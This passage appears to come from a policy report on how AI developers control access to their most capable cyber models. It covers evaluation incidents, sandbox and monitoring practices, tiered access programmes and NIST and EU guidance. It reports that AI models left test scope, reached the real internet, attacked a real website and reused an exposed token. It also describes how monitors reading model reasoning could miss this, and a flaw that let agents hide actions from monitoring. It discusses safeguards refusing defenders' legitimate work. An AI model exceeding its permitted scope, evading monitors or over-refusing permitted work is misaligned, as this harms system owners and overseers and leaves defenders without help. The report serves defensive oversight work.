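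In these incidents, an approved tester was using approved models for an approved purpose, and nobody had stolen an account. Separate permissions for each model, an end date or a second login would therefore have made no difference. Of the measures in the separated design, only the closed network would clearly have prevented the harm. The incidents are good evidence that evaluation settings are dangerous and need their own controls, but they are not evidence that shared groups are dangerous.

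OpenAI's models also reached the internet through a misconfigured environment at the same partner, Irregular, and one of them broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. A single mistake by a shared vendor can therefore affect several developers, even if each manages its own permissions correctly.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, so that they could download tools, but did not tell them how they could use it. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. In one of those two, the model reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. This supports keeping credentials where agents can't reach them, because an agent that has a credential may expose it even if nobody tries to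 steal it.

### What Anthropic asked of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August 2026, it announced that the evaluations had resumed under practices that apply to every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards. It acknowledged that until then it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

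By default, testers should now run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that connects only to the model's API. They should keep API keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation, a check aimed at the July fault. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

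Before the main runs, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it.

Anthropic wants the instructions to state which targets, actions and networks the model may use. It also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment, and in July it was false. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led the models to doubt that the systems they saw were real.

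Finally, a monitoring program that knows the scope of the exercise should watch each run. If the model leaves that scope, the program should alert a human and end the exercise. Its effectiveness depends on what it examines. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that watches network traffic doesn't rely on the model's account of events. AISI discovered its own case through unusual data transfers, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour.

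These practices do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. However, Anthropic was also preparing rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards even when the partners are not evaluating it. A developer that sorted accounts only into evaluators and customers would supervise these partners too little. It makes more sense to set requirements by model version, so that anyone who uses a reduced-safeguard model needs the separate endpoint, the named users and the end date, whether they are an evaluator or a customer.

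The published practices mostly cover how to contain the model. They include no rule about who at a testing company may use it or when their access ends, although Anthropic may set such terms in its contracts. Even if the contractor worker in the Mythos Preview case had followed all of these practices, the outsiders could still have used the worker's account.

Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, but it gave no details of how they would work. One way would be to make the safeguarded version the default and require employees to select an assigned evaluation before using any other version. This is difficult with a shared preview group because the group doesn't record who is assigned to which evaluation.

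Agents make such mistakes more serious. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a potential way for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to bypass its restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. If that user belonged to a shared preview group, those permissions would cover every preview model.

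### Whether tight permissions weaken independent scrutiny

A developer that decides exactly what evaluators may see can keep them from finding its problems. This may happen unintentionally, because nobody can list in advance everything an investigator will need. Evaluators looking for what the developer has overlooked may need broad access, even under the principle of least privilege.

Evaluators also have technical reasons for wanting to do more than question a model and read its answers. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative. According to Apollo Research (2026), a primary way to detect this is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR has gone further, arguing that evaluators of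 unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September 2026. On 16 November, the company announced a pilot with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would receive some of the resources that its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. What each organisation gets depends on what it is examining:

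| Organisation | Subject | Published scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | METR chooses its own tests within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
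| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These grants are narrow and made for a purpose, and at least Apollo's and Transluce's have a time limit. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access is limited to the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

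Critics thought that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the pilot but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The post also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who believed that the arrangement would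 make it easy to hide things. They were hardly neutral, but they had experience of such inquiries from working closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, but some of the restrictions protect secrets without hindering the investigation much. Making evaluators work on site with the developer's computers makes it harder to carry away model weights or source code, and they can still read everything on the screen. But letting the developer choose which employees they may talk to does little to prevent theft, and could easily keep them from hearing about a problem.

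METR and Redwood tested strict physical controls in their own earlier pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers they used never left the building. Even under these controls, the researchers examined internal code and documents and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The pilot was small, but it shows that closely supervised evaluators can find faults the developer has missed.

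The terms of publication were much weaker, in ways that were not necessary to control who could use a model. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what it had removed. They also had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

Time limits can also seriously weaken an investigation. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the July incidents is better. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

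These complaints don't support using a shared preview group. Membership would let METR send questions to every preview model, but it would not provide training records, source code or conversations with engineers. METR needs deep access to one training run, which a narrow grant can provide. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside a company can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls.

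The remaining difficulty is deciding who can widen a grant that turns out to be too narrow. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings without redactions. Apollo has a similar right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the pilot. These rights don't themselves grant access, but they make it harder for the developer to refuse a request merely because granting it would reveal something embarrassing.

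Public refusals work less well for internal-only models because Transluce can't publish any results about them, so the public has to rely on the committee. A developer could improve on this by letting the committee, rather than the team being assessed, decide on extra access and extensions.

Access to logs needs similar care. The developer's security team has to know which account is using Model 6, from where and how much, or it won't notice a thief. But if the team that trained the model can read the evaluators' questions in real time, it can prepare explanations or adjust the model before the tests are finished. Keeping usage records separate from the questions and answers can solve most of this. The security team would see accounts, addresses and volumes immediately, but would open the questions and answers only when something looked wrong, and would tell the evaluators it had done so.

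## How developers grant access to their most capable models

Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved outsiders use their strongest models with weaker cyber safeguards. Anthropic began in April 2026 with a short list of chosen organisations, while OpenAI was already verifying individual defenders. By late 2026, both companies had published tiers with different entry requirements. In both systems, the developer mostly approves organisations, which then decide which of their employees get access.

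### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing started with a few dozen organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Mint's *Anthropic offers Mythos to 150 additional groups* quotes the company as saying that, for all of them, "a successful attack on their codebase could be catastrophic". For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential harm is a reason to help an organisation, but it doesn't show how well the organisation would guard its accounts or how many of its employees need one.

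Glasswing partners first used Mythos Preview and then Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 generally and described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing the next versions as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

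Pairing lets a developer sell a model widely and restrict only its most dangerous uses. In an access matrix, the model would have two columns, one for each member of the pair. But the two are separated only at the endpoint, so anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5.1 would presumably have Mythos 5.1 as well.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which had let vetted security professionals use ordinary Claude models with fewer blocks. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now divide access into three tiers. The middle tier permits penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

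| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
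| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers give access to the same models, including Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the safeguards block less in the higher tiers. If two users in different tiers send Opus 5.5 the same question, one may get an exploit and the other a refusal. An access review therefore has to record each user's tier as well as which models they can use.

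Anthropic compared the effect of its safeguards at each access level using CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each challenge at each level. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for users outside the programme. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

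The model's success rate with Red Team Access was 68%. With no safeguards at all, it was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but on this test it was almost equivalent to a reduced-safeguard version. Most of the risk therefore comes with the move from the first tier to the second, and a Red Team account deserves nearly the same protection as a Specialized one.

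Limiting the number of users in each organisation reduces the risk of account theft. At the 0.5% yearly theft rate assumed for the invented developer, an attacker would have about a 31% chance each year of taking over at least one account in an organisation with 75 users, and an 11.8% chance in one with 25. But these limits apply to each organisation separately. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access, and if about 200 of them filled 25 seats each, there would be 5,000 accounts. An attacker would take over about 25 of those a year on average, unless the tier's stricter security requirements lowered the theft rate.

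As in a shared preview group, access under the programme can also carry over to new models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises each tier access to "new models moving forward", so an organisation that passed a review in October may later get a stronger model without another review. However, Anthropic exempts former Glasswing members from reapproval only for the models they already use, and it can change how much each tier's safeguards block when a new model arrives.

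### Identity checks and the end of access

An organisation that applies to the CVP gives its legal name, address and registration number. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona runs the checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic also considers whom the applicant works for and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access.

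Applicants must then attest to security controls. For Defense Access, these are multi-factor authentication (such as a password and a phone code) and API keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and phishing-resistant sign-in. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one company login for every service) and managed devices with malware protection.

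From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and prohibit long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to its own company's system and receives a token that soon expires. If a programmer accidentally publishes such a token, it will be usable for much less time than the xAI employee's key was. Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers are inconsistent. The application requirements call for replacing keys every seven days, but the setup steps require customers to turn keys off.

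The credentials expire quickly, but the approval behind them has no published end date. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Otherwise, a tester who moves to another department can keep obtaining new tokens until an administrator removes them. Making approvals expire every six months would catch some of these cases, but it would add another review for organisations that already wait more than two weeks.

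### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for defenders, in February 2026. It offered automated identity checks to individuals and more permissive models to a limited set of organisations. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's more restrictive release of Mythos Preview. OpenAI later brought the programme under the name Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks.

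OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, first giving its full cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name its members. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's safeguards.

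OpenAI's rules for Daybreak now vary by model as well as by tier:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
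| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

OpenAI's approach is closer to granting permission for each model than Anthropic's tiers are. Approval for Daybreak Red doesn't grant access to GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI could introduce GPT-6.2 Astra under stricter terms without reducing Blue users' existing access.

Under the exception for GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user gets fewer refusals if their organisation also has Red approval. Suppose a company has 300 Blue users, and OpenAI then approves it for Red because of its ten penetration testers. The number of people who can use Astra with fewer refusals rises from zero to 310, although the company needed it for only ten. At the assumed theft rate, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one of these accounts within a year is about 79%, compared with 5% for the ten testers alone. The company can avoid this by giving fewer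 people Blue access, but those who lose access also lose the help it gave them with other models.

Approval reduces refusals only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and, with recent models, the user switches it on for a request. Like an inactive role, the switch prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who has taken over the account. OpenAI has also changed the default for programs that don't specify a setting. Older models used the highest tier available, but models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards use standard safeguards.

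Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, proof of identity and a physical security key, a small device that they connect to their computer or phone to sign in. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements or lose access. Once they enrol, nobody can sign in to the account with a password or a code sent by text message, so stealing those would no longer be enough to get in.

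GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who found a leaked key on GitHub couldn't use it from their own network. If OpenAI applied this rule to its older models too, a leak like xAI's would do much less damage, but programmers who move between locations would have to connect through a company network.

OpenAI publishes no end date for a Daybreak approval, but some access will end when the company retires the model. For example, it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has already closed it to new customers.

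### From an employee's request to the model

Suppose an electricity company wants Mythos 5.1 for authorised attacks on its own systems. It uses Claude Console, Anthropic's website for customers who connect their programs to its models. Owen is one of the company's 12 penetration testers. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* and the CVP rules imply roughly these steps:

1. An administrator applies on the company's behalf. She names the testing team and its leader and sends evidence of the team's qualifications.
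2. Anthropic approves the company for Red Team Access and issues it a grant. Owen can't use Mythos 5.1 yet, because the grant belongs to the company and not to any of its employees.
3. The administrator creates a workspace, a section of the company's account with its own members, and adds the 12 testers. She can add only people from the team named in the application.
4. She turns on the grant for that workspace. The Console checks whether the workspace meets the tier's requirements and leaves the grant inactive if it doesn't.
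5. Owen's program obtains a short-lived token for the workspace and sends a question to Mythos 5.1.
6. Anthropic's system checks the token and the workspace. If the token has expired, Owen gets error 401. If he sends the request from the default workspace, he gets error 404.
7. The model answers with Red Team safeguards. Unless the company has an exemption, Anthropic keeps the exchange so that it can look for misuse.

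A misspelt model name also produces error 404, so someone who guesses model names, as the Discord group reportedly did with Mythos Preview, can't tell from the error code alone whether a guess was right. More importantly, even a correct guess fails if it is made from the wrong workspace.

The access belongs to the whole company until step 3, when the administrator decides how widely to share it. For Red Team Access, the named team and the limit of 75 restrict her choice. For Defense Access, she could add every employee to the workspace, which would recreate the shared group inside her own company. Anthropic advises against giving access to people who don't do security work, but the default rules don't limit how many people can have it.

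Companies on Anthropic's Team plan can't follow that advice. Defense Access turns on automatically for every user, and an administrator can't limit it to some of them. In a company with 60 users, six of whom do security work, the other 54 get it too. At the assumed theft rate, the chance of losing at least one account with Defense Access rises from about 3% to 26%. Anthropic limits the danger by offering Team customers only the lowest tier. The company could reduce it further by moving its six security workers to a separate account, but it would then have to apply from that account.

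Even in Owen's workspace, the system doesn't check the purpose of each request. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, but the setup steps don't link each request to a particular test. If Owen attacks his former employer's systems instead of the electricity company's, his request passes the same checks, though monitoring might catch him later. The invented developer's rule for Model 6 was stricter because each request had to name an approved evaluation that had not ended.

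Every administrator counts towards the seat limit, and if the total exceeds it, all the workspaces lose access until the total comes down. A company that added a 76th person during an emergency could lock out the other 75. Refusing only the extra person would enforce the same limit without that risk.

### The same models on cloud platforms

Many companies use Claude through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which manage permissions differently. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approval on three of these services "applies to every workspace" in a linked account. Under the newer rules, the customer turns on a tier for each linked account. In either case, a company that runs all its projects in one cloud account must use its own settings to keep other staff from using the model. Anthropic suggests keeping each grant in a separate workspace,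 role or cloud account.

On the Google Cloud Agent Platform, a customer links each project separately, accepts an additional safety agreement for it, and turns on data sharing for every model and location it uses. A company could put its penetration testers in one project and leave the others unlinked. This takes more work than linking a whole account, but nobody in the other projects gets access by accident.

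One company's access rules don't always carry over to another company's platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS hosts models from several developers. The CVP normally requires people to review conversations that automated monitors have flagged. Bedrock doesn't support this yet, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from its data retention rules.

AWS's sample setup for the older Mythos Preview has customers generate a long-term API key. This is convenient for someone trying the model for the first time, but the CVP is now phasing out this kind of credential. The sample doesn't show how Glasswing partners actually connected. Neither AWS's nor Microsoft's catalogue page for this gated preview gives the rules for admitting or removing a customer.

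OpenAI's customers manage access to Daybreak through two sets of permissions. A company uses roles and groups to control who can use Daybreak in ChatGPT, and in Codex when staff sign in through ChatGPT. For programs that use the API, it enables Daybreak for particular projects. When a tester leaves, an administrator therefore has to remove their access in both places. OpenAI recommends leaving Daybreak off in the default settings and turning it on only for the intended role, so that new employees don't get it automatically.

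### What employees can use

Developers have published much less about their own staff's access. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

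Anthropic also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, a program that gets into the company's network might be able to send requests to a model's server just because it is on that network. With the check, it has to prove that it is, for example, the service that runs evaluations. This authentication only establishes which service is making the request. The server still needs a rule about which services may use which models, and Anthropic hasn't described one.

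OpenAI bases internal access on a model's stage of development, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises a post the company published on 18 November 2026. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. During research, it has no live internet access. Before employees can use it more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.

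The stages control when people can use a model, but not who can use it. EconoTimes doesn't say which employees get access at the second stage. If all of them do, OpenAI has a shared preview group that gets access after a safety review of the model. The review would make the model less likely to cause harm on its own, but would do little against a thief who takes over an employee's account.

OpenAI's Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The quick halt matters more for a misbehaving model than for a stolen account, because somebody has to recognise the theft before sending the instruction.

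### Whether narrow access shuts out defenders

Many security professionals object to these restrictions because they can hurt the people trying to stop attacks. While responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, and they refused. Forlini reports that Hugging Face said it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. The safeguards therefore delayed Hugging Face's response, and they did nothing to stop the attacker.

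Safety filters can also interrupt routine work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (April 2026) wrote that a filter blocked his request when he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, the software programmers use to track changes to code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across frontier models.

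Defenders complained more loudly in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) attributes the suspension to a White House directive of 12 June, which banned any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to tbreak.

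The suspension shows how much defenders had come to depend on these models within a few months. It is weaker evidence against narrow permissions, since a government order caused it and it cut off everyone, including users Anthropic had already vetted. Bloomberg Government didn't report why Anthropic suspended American users too. One possible reason is that a developer that approves whole organisations doesn't know each employee's nationality. Permissions for named people might have allowed a narrower suspension, but Anthropic would have had to collect more personal information. Narrowing the suspension would still have been difficult for a generally available model like Fable 5.

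A narrower suspension could also have harmed defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, pointed out that security companies depend on engineers from many countries. She warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push people into less visible workarounds. One such workaround would be borrowing a colleague's account.

Supporters of finer permissions can argue that they let a developer admit more people. When Anthropic had only one level of access to Mythos, admitting a small hospital's security team meant giving it the same access as a company that tests power grids. Defense Access gives the hospital useful capabilities with less risk, so Anthropic can offer a decision in two days and set no default limit on users. In April, OpenAI similarly presented identity checks and additional tiers as a way to give defenders broad access.

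The CyScenarioBench results partly support this reply. Under Defense Access, safeguards stopped 92% of attempts at complex attacks, but a persistent attacker could try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 81%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model probably succeeds repeatedly at a few easier tasks and fails at the rest. Someone who triggered that many blocks would also be easy to notice if the developer was watching the account.

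The test also doesn't measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work, so a tier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic warns CVP members that they may still get refusals for permitted tasks, but it hasn't published how often this happens. A developer could measure this by having experienced defenders attempt a fixed set of ordinary tasks under each tier.

Even with three tiers, some defenders can't get the access they need. An independent penetration tester can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic and can't apply for Daybreak Red. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to a set of US organisations. A company that needs help during an attack can't wait two days for approval, let alone two weeks, so defenders have to apply before they know they'll need access. Temporary approval for verified victims would help, but criminals would try to pose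 as victims, so the developer would have to check quickly with a known contact at the company.

Developers have good reason to keep widening access. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. This is probably an undercount, because the 33 reports behind it cover only some partners. The total doesn't show how many of these flaws a less restricted model would also have found, or how many the partners have fixed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

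Developers can also help some defenders without giving them access to a restricted model. Anthropic's OSS Scanner uses its strongest models to check open-source projects for security flaws for free. The volunteers who maintain a project can benefit from the scans without access to those models, so an intruder who takes over a volunteer's computer may learn about unfixed flaws but can't use the models to attack anyone else. This works for finding flaws in published code, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed a model to examine its own systems during the attack.

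## What security standards and researchers recommend

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own access rules, but they can draw on extensive advice from government agencies and researchers. Most of this advice is based on expert judgement and past incidents rather than on measurements of how many break-ins each control prevents, and very little of it is legally binding on AI developers.

### The general security catalogue

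The most detailed advice is in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. According to KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST writes such publications mainly for US government agencies, but they often become de facto standards in industry. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) bases its own access standards on the catalogue. It applies account management and access enforcement to all its systems, but separation of duties and least privilege only where a failure would have a moderate or high impact.

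The catalogue covers any kind of technology, so a developer has to work out for itself how each control applies to preview models.

Under the account management control, an organisation sets criteria for joining each group or role, records what each account may do, and reviews accounts regularly. When someone changes jobs or no longer needs access, the organisation must tell its account managers within a set time. If Luc, the invented developer's French-language reviewer, moved to another project, his access to Model 2 would come up for removal even if he still worked for the same vendor.

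NIST lets each organisation choose the criteria for group membership and the intervals between reviews. The invented developer could therefore keep its shared preview group, admit anyone whose manager agrees, check once a year that all 400 members still work there, and claim to have followed the account management control. NIST also suggests disabling accounts that nobody has used for some time. That wouldn't remove Luc's unused permission for Model 6, because he signs in every day to use Model 2.

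The least privilege control is much harder to reconcile with the shared group, because it allows people only the access they need for their assigned tasks, and members need only 600 of the group's 2,400 permissions. Under an optional addition to the control, organisations periodically review whether people still need their privileges and remove those they don't. An honest review would require the developer to remove 1,800 permissions, and the shared group would no longer exist.

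NIST's access enforcement control requires a system to apply the permissions the organisation has approved, and it allows both roles and attributes as ways to do this. NIST warns that roles can increase risk when they give members more access than their work requires, so a developer can't satisfy NIST just by calling its preview group a role.

NIST's warnings about "group accounts" concern single logins that several people use, which make it hard to tell who did what. They don't apply to shared preview groups, because each member has their own account and the log still records which account made each request.

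### Two approvers and emergency access

For sensitive actions, NIST offers the option of dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system carries it out. Suppose the invented developer has ten administrators, each with a 0.5% chance per year of losing their account to an attacker. The chance of an attacker taking over at least one account in a year is about 4.9%, but the chance of taking over at least two is only about 0.11%. The second figure is too low if the administrators share a sign-in system that an attacker could break into, or a manager who could pressure them. NIST also recommends that organisations consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

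NIST advises separation of duties, so that the people who administer access don't also administer the audit records. That way, an administrator who secretly adds a friend to Model 6's list can't erase the evidence.

The catalogue also covers emergencies, when defenders may not be able to wait two days for approval. An organisation can create an emergency account that bypasses the normal process and shuts off automatically after a set period. It can also let certain people override an access rule under defined conditions, with a record of each override. A developer could use either method to give a known hospital security team access to a stronger model during an attack.

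None of these controls reliably stops people from sharing what they are allowed to see. NIST describes mandatory access control, which prevents users from passing their privileges to others, but acknowledges that the policy applies only within the system. In the Mythos Preview case, such a policy could have stopped the contractor worker from granting a friend access inside Anthropic's system, but not from copying an answer into Discord.

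A rule against outsiders might not have applied to the worker either. NIST has an optional control that bans outside users from privileged access, such as managing accounts or encryption keys. A developer could extend the ban to models with reduced safeguards. But NIST counts contractors as insiders if the organisation gives them a status equivalent to that of employees, so the developer would still have to decide which contractors need which models.

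### Zero trust

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* recommends assuming that an attacker is already inside the network, so each request for a resource needs its own decision, as in fine-grained authorization. Many organisations instead check people when they enter the internal network and then let them reach a wide range of systems.

The document compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends keeping these zones as small as possible. The shared preview group puts all six models in one zone. Airports also check boarding passes at the gate, which is closer to a separate permission for each model.

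NIST also states that permission to use one resource should not automatically give access to another. Of the general standards, this one conflicts most clearly with the shared group, whose members can use Model 6 because someone approved them to try preview models in general. Following it would also prevent a new model from opening to all 400 members on the day the developer adds it.

Zero trust also limits what people can see. If Luc's account can use only Model 2, the system doesn't need to show him the names of the other five.

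NIST calls these principles an ideal that organisations may not fully achieve. It expects most of them to combine zero trust with older network defences and to make the change gradually, one use case at a time. For the invented developer, the obvious place to start is Model 6. NIST also acknowledges that access checks can cause delays, which it wants to keep small. It lists users' experience of zero trust, and attackers' response to it, among the subjects that need more research. The lack of research on users' experience is important because slow approvals can drive staff to share credentials. NIST's support for narrow permissions doesn't show how much inconvenience a research team will tolerate.

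### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls adjusted for a particular technology or use. In January, NIST (2026) published a discussion draft for predictive AI, using as examples software that forecasts when machines will need repair and software that screens job applicants. Neither example is much like a developer testing its next frontier model, but the draft's version of least privilege is still useful because it covers services, models, AI agents and automated training pipelines as well as people.

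The draft also suggests giving each training pipeline, model-serving program and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to the data, model files and computers they need. At the invented developer, the script that tests Model 6 every night would have its own account instead of using Dana's. Someone who stole the script's key could reach Model 6 but nothing else Dana can use, and the developer could cancel the key without locking her out.

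A volume of controls for AI developers is due later in the series. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes that this volume connect the general catalogue to two other NIST documents, one on secure software development for AI and one on the misuse of powerful models. NIST planned to publish the first formal drafts of the series by about June 2026 and, if it has the resources, to finish every volume in 2027. But according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the January outline was still the only overlay text available on 20 October 2026. The main change that day was to the project's name, because an executive order had told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

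The overlays will be optional for companies even once they are finished. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's guidance has more legal force. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

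CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, examine models or order recalls.

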